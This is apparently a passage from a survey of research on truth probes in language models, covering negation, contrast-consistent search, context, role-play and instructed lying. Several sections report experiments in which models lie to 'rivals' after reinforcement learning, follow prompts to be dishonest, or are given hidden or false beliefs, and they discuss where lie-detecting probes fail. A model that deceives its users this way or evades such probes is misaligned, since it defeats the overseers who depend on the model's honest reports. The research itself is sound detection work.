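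On a topic held out of training, t_G separated true from false statements well, whether affirmative or negated, while t_P did well on affirmative statements but got nearly every negated one wrong. Adding statements with "and" and "or" did not require a third direction. The researchers also built a classifier from t_G and a separate direction for polarity, with an adjustment for sentence length. On new topics, the classifier was no better than logistic regression trained on the same balanced data (93.9% against 94.5%), so training on enough negated statements fixes much of the problem with negation. The classifier did better on "and" and "or" statements (75% against 70%) and much better on lies that the model told in role-play (95% against 79%). The conference version by Bürger and colleagues gives 94% for the lies.

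The τ·p column gives the truth value of the statement without "not". The position along t_P might therefore be a semantic value, in roughly Lewis's or Dummett's sense, that the model uses to compute the value of the negated sentence.

A more mundane explanation is that t_P tracks how closely the words in a sentence are associated. "Moon", "orbit" and "Earth" go together with or without "not", and Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature that would behave this way. One observation by Bürger and colleagues favors this explanation. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along t_G but not along t_P. If t_P held the truth value of the sentence without "not", the comparisons should have separated along it too. Few pairs of numbers are closely associated, so an association feature would not be expected to separate them.

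t_G also may not be a single feature. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features, in which case a probe could fail when the text changes. Bürger replied that ruling this out would require testing every such change, but pointed out that t_G had carried over from short statements to role-play.

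### The trouble with labels

Better training data can solve the problem with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences that they can label, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining sentences, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would score as well on them as a probe for truth, and could score better where the labels are wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true.

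Researchers can remove some of these alternatives, for example by including unpopular truths in the training set. Levinstein and Herrmann think researchers can't remove all of them, because they would eventually run out of sentences they could label with confidence.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, rests on the idea that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that few other features in a model follow this pattern. It works as follows:

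1. Turn each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a probe of the form σ(w · a + b) to give each text a probability. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.

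Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the confidence loss, a probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5. Here are four possible results for the pair about cats:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
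|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "yes". The bottom row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, so the method does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the method using whichever reading was more accurate.

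Over ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for general bias toward one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations did not drop (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The right answer could therefore still be decoded when the model gave more wrong answers, although nobody tested whether the model used it.

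Levinstein and Herrmann could not get similar results with plain sentences and their negations. Their probes reached a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest possible score because either end of a probe's output can be read as "true". In two of the three layers they tried, the probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, despite the subtraction in step 2.

They also argued that improving the subtraction would not be enough. The opposite of "true and commonly believed" is "false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of the two add up to 1, so a probe for that property can also satisfy the consistency requirement.

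### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this worry is justified. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

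Probes trained in practice give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For these, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any probe can be converted into one that sorts the questions in any way one likes, at the same loss. The conversion replaces p with 1 − p wherever the original sorting differs from the desired one. (This requires a slightly corrected version of the confidence loss, which treats high and low probabilities alike.)

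The proofs show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a weighted sum of activations might be unable to compute them. The researchers therefore ran experiments on movie reviews, using "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No" and adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, many of the probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy but classified the reviews no better than chance.

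In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews with whom everyone agrees. It then gave a review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the tone of the review. A plot of the activations showed two large groups, one for each opinion, each containing smaller groups for positive and negative reviews. Both the opinion and the tone could be decoded, and the method found the more prominent of the two.

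Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that Chinchilla encodes "true according to Alice". The prompt gives both Alice's opinion and the proposed answer as "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only detect whether the two words match.

That explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which Alice never stated an opinion on the text at issue. According to the prompt, she always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half the probes predicted Alice's answer, and the rest predicted the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

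Later research tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the failed assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No", and proposes another way to prepare the activations. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that requiring more kinds of consistency would help, because encoding what various people believe is useful for predicting internet text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts.

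### True, false and neither

All the probes so far sort statements into two groups. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025; latest version October 2026) adds a third group, "neither", for statements where what the model has learned gives too little support to either the statement or its negation.

This conflicts with the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. A second disputed assumption is that a researcher's labels show what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for treating it as false. A third is that the evidence of truth must be found at the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the statement has no truth value before "Latvia", and the model need not carry the result through to the period.

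Their probe therefore examines every token. To find the signal for "true", it goes through these steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to whole statements, on the assumption that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal and no token in the other statements does.
2. Relabel the highest-scoring tokens of the true statements as carrying the signal, provided they belong to the part that settles the matter (here "Latvia"). Relabel all the others as not carrying it.
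3. Fit a new linear classifier to the relabeled tokens.

The researchers repeat this for "false" and "neither" and combine the three scores into probabilities. They then use conformal prediction to convert these probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with several labels, or none, means the probe cannot classify the statement with confidence.

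The researchers tested this on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Statements that were neither true nor false used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes designed only to separate true from false, including those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, often confidently classified such statements as one or the other, even with an added option to abstain. The three-way probe did best on new topics and, unlike the others, did about as well on whole sentences as on last tokens. Asking the models directly worked poorly because they tended to favor one of the three answers.

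This is good evidence that two-way probes give misleading results for statements outside their training data. The meaning of "neither" is less clear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define it as a lack of support, but a probe could classify these statements correctly by detecting unfamiliar names. A semanticist might also say that "Staakess" refers to nothing, so the sentence is neither true nor false for the same reason as "The king of France is bald". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples.

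They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are far from exact opposites. The way they train the probe would explain some of this. Suppose true, false and "neither" statements lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. The direction from the average of the other two groups to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, whereas exact opposites would have −1. Both directions also have to separate the decisive tokens from all the others, which makes the two directions more alike.

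### Which models have a consistent truth direction?

In 2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argued against Levinstein and Herrmann that when a probe fails on negated statements, the model may be at fault. The paper trained probes on affirmative statements alone, tested them on the negations, and counted the topics on which AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 (out of 6) |
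|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

For the three smaller models, the chat versions had the same counts. In the more capable models, the choice of probe also made little difference. In terms of Bürger and colleagues' equation, the general direction seems to outweigh the polarity-sensitive one as models improve. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's comparison of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, where "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the smaller model and in the same direction in the larger one.

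The threshold of 0.5 is low, since a probe only has to do better than chance to pass it. The result also doesn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about labels, because a probe for common belief would handle negation well too. The 2025 paper grants that such probes probably capture an overlap between what people widely accept and what is objectively true.

### What a successful probe entitles us to say

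If a probe classifies 94% of new statements correctly, the labels are decodable, meaning that a rule of the probe's form, fitted to the training statements and their labels, recovers the labels of similar statements from the same layer. This accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information or whether "truth" is the right name for it.

How far the rule extends depends heavily on the training set. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that more varied training data improved probes considerably, while the number of examples mattered less. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes carried over well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. A later study that Bürger co-wrote, *Stress-Testing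 LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, and many failed. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), probes that worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

The standard training sets also don't show whether a probe detects truth about the actual world or truth relative to the context. They consist of isolated statements with no story or premise before them, so the two kinds of truth coincide, and a probe for either would produce the same results. Bürger and colleagues tested their probe on role-play lies, such as a real estate agent's denial that a house has termites. The house exists only in the prompt, so the denial is false only relative to the prompt. The probe recognized most such lies, although it was trained only on statements about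 the actual world. But no prompt in that test contradicted a fact about the actual world, as a novel does when it makes London the capital of France.

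## Do the values follow the premises in the prompt?

Researchers have to put context before a statement to distinguish its truth in the actual world from its truth given that context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed premises before each statement and measured how much a probe's probability changed. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how a model's truth direction turns when the prompt includes evidence about a claim. Both studies found that context changes the values, but it is harder to tell whether context updates a single value or adds a second one.

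### Five versions of a prompt

One of the two datasets that Schouten and colleagues used, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions along with facts that support the right answer. A prompt asks, for example, why heavy fog reduces visibility. Then come the premises, and last the hypothesis, which is a sentence stating that a particular answer is correct or incorrect. The researchers varied the premises in five ways:

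| Version | Example of a premise |
|---|---|
| None | (the hypothesis follows the question directly) |
| Affirmed | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets" is correct |
| Negated | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets" is incorrect |
| Scrambled | The statement "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" is correct |
| Unrelated | The statement "Difficulty seeing means visibility decreases" is correct |

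They negated premises with "incorrect" because "not" can negate only part of a sentence. For example, "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children. The "unrelated" premises for the science questions are on the same topic but don't help establish the answer.

The premises in the other dataset, SNLI, are picture captions, such as "Four children are playing in some water", which might be paired with the hypothesis "The children are wet". The model never sees the picture, so it has no knowledge of its own to compare with the caption. An unrelated caption is one that describes a different picture.

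The researchers took activations from the period at the end of the hypothesis in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and in two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model. They used four kinds of probe, which were logistic regression, difference of means, contrast-consistent search and a more stable variant of that search. The variant looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation are mirror images. They trained each kind of probe once on hypotheses without premises and once on hypotheses with affirmed premises, then tested it on all five versions of the prompt.

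### What a denied premise should do

Suppose the prompt labels "Fog is made of water droplets" as incorrect. A model that accepts this label should assign the hypothesis a lower probability, because the premise no longer supports the claim that droplets scatter the light. Schouten and colleagues call the result a conditional belief. A model could instead rely on its own estimate of whether fog consists of droplets, in which case the prompt's label shouldn't matter. They call this a marginal belief, and they count both kinds as legitimate. A prior belief ignores the context altogether.

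To measure which of these a probe resembles, they start from the premise effect:

premise effect = p(affirmed) − p(none)

Here p(affirmed) is the probability that the probe gives the hypothesis after an affirmed premise, and p(none) is the probability without any premise. Four error scores use the premise effect as their unit:

- E1 = |p(scrambled) − p(none)| / |premise effect|
- E2 = |p(unrelated) − p(none)| / |premise effect|
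- E3 = (p(negated) − p(none)) / premise effect, or 0 if this is negative
- E4 = |p(negated) − p(affirmed)| / |premise effect|

E1 and E2 should be 0 on any view, since neither gibberish nor an irrelevant fact affects whether the hypothesis is true. E3 is positive when denying a premise moves the hypothesis's value in the same direction as affirming it, which is an error for a conditional belief. E4 is positive when that value depends on whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise, which is an error for a marginal belief. E3 and E4 always sum to at least 1, so no probe can score well on both.

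The following averages come from Llama-2-7B, for a logistic regression probe at layer 14 that the researchers trained on science questions with affirmed premises:

| Premises | Hypotheses they entail | Hypotheses they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Negated | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.49 (both kinds together) | |

For the entailed hypotheses, these averages give a premise effect of 0.91 − 0.49 = 0.42, an E3 of (0.60 − 0.49)/0.42 = 0.26, and an E4 of (0.91 − 0.60)/0.42 = 0.74. The published scores are 0.08 for E3 and 1.16 for E4. They differ partly because the researchers calculated the scores for each example and then averaged them, leaving out extreme values.

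Another likely reason is that the figure of 0.49 seems to combine entailed and contradicted hypotheses. The entailed ones are correct answers to school questions, so a model should find them fairly probable even without premises. If the average for these alone were 0.65, the premise effect would be 0.26, E3 would be 0 and E4 would be 0.31/0.26 = 1.19, close to the published scores. On this reading, a denied premise makes a correct answer slightly less probable than no premise does, so the probe behaves much more like a conditional belief than a marginal one.

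The results for pictures are less clear. A similar probe at layer 26 had an E3 of 0.44 and an E4 of 0.61, which puts it between the two kinds of belief. One probe trained without premises gave entailed hypotheses an average of 0.67 after an affirmed caption and 0.75 after a denied one. Schouten and colleagues attribute this to a known flaw in the dataset. The wording of a hypothesis partly predicts whether it is labeled true, so a probe can learn the wording instead of truth.

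Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also shifted the balance toward E4 errors in the later layers of OLMo-7B. Whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise therefore affected the tuned model more than the original. The researchers suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions in the prompt as true. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

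### No layer ignored the premises

If a model kept its prior belief separate from the context, a probe at some layer might classify hypotheses better than chance without responding to premises. Schouten and colleagues looked for such a probe in Llama-2-7B and found none. Even probes trained without premises responded to them. At layer 14, one such probe scored entailed hypotheses 0.75 after affirmed premises and 0.61 after negated ones.

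The probes also responded to premises that should have had no effect. For probes trained without premises, E1 and E2 were often close to 1, which means that scrambled and unrelated premises moved the probability about as far as a relevant premise did. One probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored even higher (1.80 for scrambled premises and 1.45 for unrelated ones). Training with premises reduced the scores but didn't bring them near 0. The probe in the worked example had an E1 of 0.43 and an E2 of 0.56.

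These scores count movement in either direction, so a bad score doesn't mean that gibberish supports the hypothesis as a real premise would. Gibberish could raise a probe's value for one example and lower it for the next. But if adding random letters changes the value half as much as adding a premise does, the value is at best a noisy record of what follows from the premises. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to the models. They acknowledge that the probes could be at fault, although the use of several kinds of probe makes this less likely.

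The researchers also compared the probes with the models' own outputs, using the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" as the next token. On science questions with affirmed premises, Llama-2-7B's output favored the right option 80% of the time, while the probe at layer 14 was right 95% of the time. On pictures, the output was right 62% of the time and the best probes 95%. So activations can carry information about what follows from the premises that the output doesn't fully reflect. An unused context-relative truth value would produce this kind of gap, but the gap is weak evidence for one because the researchers trained the probes on labeled examples and did not train the model on the task.

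### Changing the value of a premise

If the model uses a premise's truth value to work out the hypothesis's truth value, changing the first inside the model should also change the second. Schouten and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B with the science questions. In layers 8 to 14, they moved the activations of affirmed premises toward "false" along the truth direction, but only at the tokens for "correct" or "incorrect" and the period after them. Then they read the hypothesis's truth value with a probe that used the same direction.

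The intervention made hypotheses that the premises entail less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that the premises contradict more probable. For comparison, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premises lowered the average for entailed hypotheses from 0.85 to 0.59, according to a difference-of-means probe at layer 15 of the same model. The intervention's largest effect on entailed hypotheses was therefore somewhat more than a third of the effect of rewriting the premises.

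The effects on the two kinds of hypothesis were opposite, so the model must have combined the premise's value with information about how the two sentences are related. If it had merely copied the change from the premise to the hypothesis, both kinds would have become less probable. The strength of the push does not explain the result, since the researchers used the same strength for every direction and the direction found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than the others.

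This makes the premise's truth value a good candidate for an intermediate value. But the researchers measured only the probe's output for the hypothesis and did not check whether the model's answer changed. The result also bears only indirectly on Lewis's semantic values, because the premise and the hypothesis are separate sentences and the model needs only one truth value for each.

### How far context turns the truth direction

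Adarsh and colleagues, at the University of Copenhagen, measured the difference between "true" and "false" activations separately for each claim, instead of following a single probe. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on claims about politics, science, geography, films and law. Each claim came with a relevant text, such as a fact-checker's evidence or a film synopsis. For each claim, they wrote four prompts that told the model to either support or refute it, with or without the text. They kept only the claims for which the model obeyed all four prompts.

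They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began to answer. The truth vector for a claim at a given layer is

v = activation before the true answer − activation before the false answer

Each claim has one such vector with context, v_c, and one without, v_n. Two numbers describe how they differ:

θ = arccos( (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖) )

relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

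If v_n is (1, 0) and v_c is (1, 1), the angle θ is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 2. The formula squares the lengths, so a relative magnitude of 2 means v_c is about 1.4 times as long as v_n.

The angle went through three phases:

1. In the early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles.
2. In the middle layers, the angle fell sharply. In the Llama and Mistral models it began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models the fall began around layers 14 to 16 and ended between layers 20 and 25.
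3. In the later layers, the angle stayed roughly level for most datasets but rose again for some.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) helps explain the first phase. It measured, in the same Llama model, how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant. The early layers may therefore not yet have a stable truth direction for context to preserve.

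The sharpest contrast came from ConflictQA, a dataset that pairs claims with a text that either agrees with or contradicts what models have learned. Contradicting texts consistently produced larger angles, and in three of the four models the angle grew again in the later layers. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that signals from memory and from the prompt still compete in those layers.

Comparisons with irrelevant text support the idea that contradiction itself has an effect. In the last layer of the Llama model, a contradicting text turned the truth vector 22 degrees further than random letters did, and 13 degrees further than a text about some other claim. A text that agreed with the model's knowledge turned it about 10 degrees less than a text about some other claim. In the smaller models, a relevant text often turned the vector no more than an irrelevant one did, and it mainly affected the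 vector's length.

Contradiction mostly changes the vector's direction, and the lengths don't follow the same pattern as the angles. Context made the vector longer in the last layer of the Llama model for all eight sets of claims, though negligibly for one. The other models gave mixed results. In three of the four models, texts that agreed with the model's knowledge lengthened the vector more than contradicting texts did (for Llama, the relative magnitudes were 1.34 and 1.20).

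Calling these quantities changes in *truth* is problematic. The true answer supports a true claim and refutes a false one, so relabeling a true claim as false would reverse both of its truth vectors but leave the angle between them and their relative magnitude unchanged. The three phases would therefore look identical if every label in the dataset were wrong. The angle measures how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it.

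The labels matter in other parts of the study. Probes trained across many claims were most accurate in the middle layers, and steering along directions found this way usually flipped the models' answers. But the angle correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False". Context can evidently change the activations a lot without a matching change in the output.

### One value or two?

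Adarsh and colleagues note that the angle never reaches zero, and they take this to suggest that models maintain distinct representations for statements with and without context. The representations do differ between prompts, but the two vectors come from separate runs of the model, one with the context and one without it. Two values would exist side by side only if both were present in the same run.

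Fitting a new truth direction for each condition can also exaggerate the differences between conditions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a fact in the prompt and told it to misreport the fact to certain users, then varied the system prompt in 14 ways. When the probe was refitted for each variant, its AUROC on the misreported facts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas the AUROC of a single probe fitted once ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Similarly, Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth directions considerably, although the request adds no information about the statement.

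Schouten and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes without premises and applying them unchanged to prompts with premises. The probes' readings changed, which the researchers treat as evidence that models don't store prior and contextual beliefs independently. The simplest explanation is a single value that context updates. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also fits this explanation. It tested probes for plain facts on summaries and on questions about a supplied passage, and according to Adarsh and colleagues, the probes carried over.

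However, a model with two separate values could produce the same result. One number in the activation could encode truth in the world and another could encode truth given the context, with the two agreeing when there is no premise.

| Statement | World value | Context value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no premise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False, no premise | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True in the world, false given the premises | 1 | −1 | 0 |

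A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two rows would give both numbers equal weight, since both predict the label perfectly. In the third row its score would fall from 2 to 0 even though the world value had not changed, so the probe would respond to premises in every layer. If the context value instead stayed blank until a premise appeared, the probe would learn only the world value, and the finding that no layer ignores the premises would be evidence against separate storage. Nobody knows whether the context value is set before a premise appears.

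Training on affirmed premises doesn't separate the values, because the science premises are true and whatever they entail is also true in the world. Separating them requires premises that contradict what the model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts designed to convince Llama-3.3-70B of false facts, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. For most of the facts, a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

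In a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers found that the activations still distinguished false facts in the prompt from true ones, even though the previous result looks like the prompt overwriting a single value. They gave the model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 true facts it already knew, and trained probes to pick out the false facts across all these topics. The probes succeeded on topics left out of their training, and the only false facts they missed were plausible ones that the model had learned through fine-tuning. A standard probe might still have treated the false and true facts in the prompt alike.

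Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference in representation does not imply disbelief, so the difference a probe detects need not be a second truth value. When they analyzed one of the stricter probes, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. A model could represent a claim as hypothetical or odd without encoding that it is false in the actual world.

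Sutradhar and Roger found a more specific signal in Qwen3-8B, consisting of words such as "false" and "wrong". They got similar results when the model only read the prompt, so the signal was not just a reaction to text that the fine-tuned model had written. This is the best evidence so far that a model can register a premise as false while the premise is in its prompt. They did not test whether the model also encoded, in the same run, what would be true if the premise were true.

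## Do the values follow a role, a story or an instruction?

When a language model plays Aristotle, it may write that the Sun goes around the Earth. That sentence is false in reality but true according to Aristotle, and it is the answer the prompt calls for. A probe trained on ordinary statements could be tracking any of these properties, because they coincide in such statements.

### Opposite day

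In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a children's game to separate two of these properties. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They then added each possible answer to each question and recorded the activation at the answer token, which gave them activations for both right and wrong answers, whichever the model would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find a "factuality" direction.

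To follow this direction over a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

Each answer's score is the probe's weighted sum. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so the margin measures only how far correct answers score above incorrect ones along the direction.

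In the opposite-day prompt, the user asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two scripted examples follow, in which the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is a million times larger than the Sun. After this prompt, Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples, so wrong answers scored as more "factual" than right ones. A direction for ethics also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3-14B as well.

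Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. A little algebra shows how that could happen. Let w be +1 for an answer that is true in the actual world and −1 for a false one, and let r be +1 for an answer that the prompt calls for and −1 for the other. Suppose the direction mixes the two:

score = αw + βr

In an ordinary prompt, w and r are equal, so the score is (α + β)w. In an opposite-day prompt, r = −w, so the score is (α − β)w, which changes sign when β is larger than α.

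Jayabahu calls such complete agreement between two labels in the training data "perfect aliasing" and shows that it can make probe results misleading. In one experiment, the prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a secret bit (0 or 1), and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. The trained model lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still decode the truth from the final-layer activations in conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 1.000, although it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

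### A direction meant to survive the game

Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy, adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set and labeling the answers by whether they were factually true. Since w and r disagreed in half the data, a direction that relied on r would misclassify many answers. They also chose the layer partly by how well the direction worked on held-out questions under the opposite-day prompt. But they don't report a separate accuracy for the new direction on inverted answers, so it is hard to say how completely the remedy worked.

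If it did work, truth in the actual world can be decoded from Gemma's activations while its answer expresses the reverse. Gemma would probably still use that value as an intermediate step, since a model presumably has to work out the real answer before it can give the opposite. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers read the activation at the answer token, when the answer was already in the text. They acknowledge that this leaves no straightforward way to verify the causal role of these values.

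### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, replaced the game with a plain order. They asked models to judge statements "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, a prompt that demanded honesty, and one that told the model to be dishonest and judge incorrectly. These are some of the results for simple affirmative statements:

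| Model | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, truthful prompt | Correct, deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 96.1% | 92.2% |

The paper describes all its models as readily following the deceptive prompt, which is too strong. Mistral-7B mostly went on giving correct answers.

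Long and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the two models that obeyed best to predict the answer that the prompt called for. The probes did well under all three prompts and were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie and that later layers only change the chosen word, though they acknowledge that probes cannot prove this.

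The same aliasing weakens this inference. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with the labels swapped. It would succeed whether the activation encoded the truth, the planned lie or both. Long and colleagues also write that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the required answer under all three prompts. If so, that counts against their account. A true statement would have to lie on the "True" side of the boundary under the honest prompt and on the "False" side under the deceptive one, so the signal would already have flipped by the middle layers.

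They also compared sparse autoencoder features across prompts. In Llama, the average features for statements about cities differed sharply between the truthful and deceptive prompts around layers 10–15, and much less between the truthful and neutral prompts. But averages over a balanced set of statements can't reveal a flipped truth value. If a feature is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and lying reverses this, its average is 0.5 either way. The shift must therefore come from something that the deceptive prompt changes across statements generally, which could be an intention to deceive or just the presence of words such as "dishonest".

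### Role-play conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then tested their improved direction on longer conversations. One was a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers inserted both scripts as though Gemma had written them, then asked it general questions and questions about the topic of the conversation.

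| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

The margin followed the same pattern as the answers, staying roughly the same for general facts and turning negative for questions on the topic. The reversal appeared across the layers from which the researchers could reliably decode factuality. What reversed is debatable for questions about consciousness, since the researchers had to count "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" They included the chakra conversation because its questions are less ambiguous.

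Training on opposite day had not prevented the reversal, and the likely reason is that it separated only two of the three properties that matter. Someone who plays opposite day still believes the real answers. A character who preaches about chakras does not. For the factually correct answer to a question, the three properties are as follows:

| Situation | True in the world | True according to the role | What the prompt calls for |
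|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | yes | yes | yes |
| Opposite day | yes | yes | no |
| Chakra role-play, on its topic | yes | no | no |

The researchers trained their direction on the first two situations, where truth in the world and truth according to the role are the same, so it could depend on either. The reversal in the third situation suggests that it depended heavily on the role.

In the role-play, the decoded value and the answer changed together. A probe for what the character accepts as true would therefore agree with the output, and the experiment did not reveal a separate value for truth in the real world. This makes the result weaker evidence for an unexpressed value than the opposite-day experiment.

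The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues did intervene, but on a different direction. They read it just before the answer, and it predicted whether the model would say "yes". With no conversation, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely, but in the consciousness conversation the effect did not reverse. So a direction that affects the output can have different effects at different points in a conversation.

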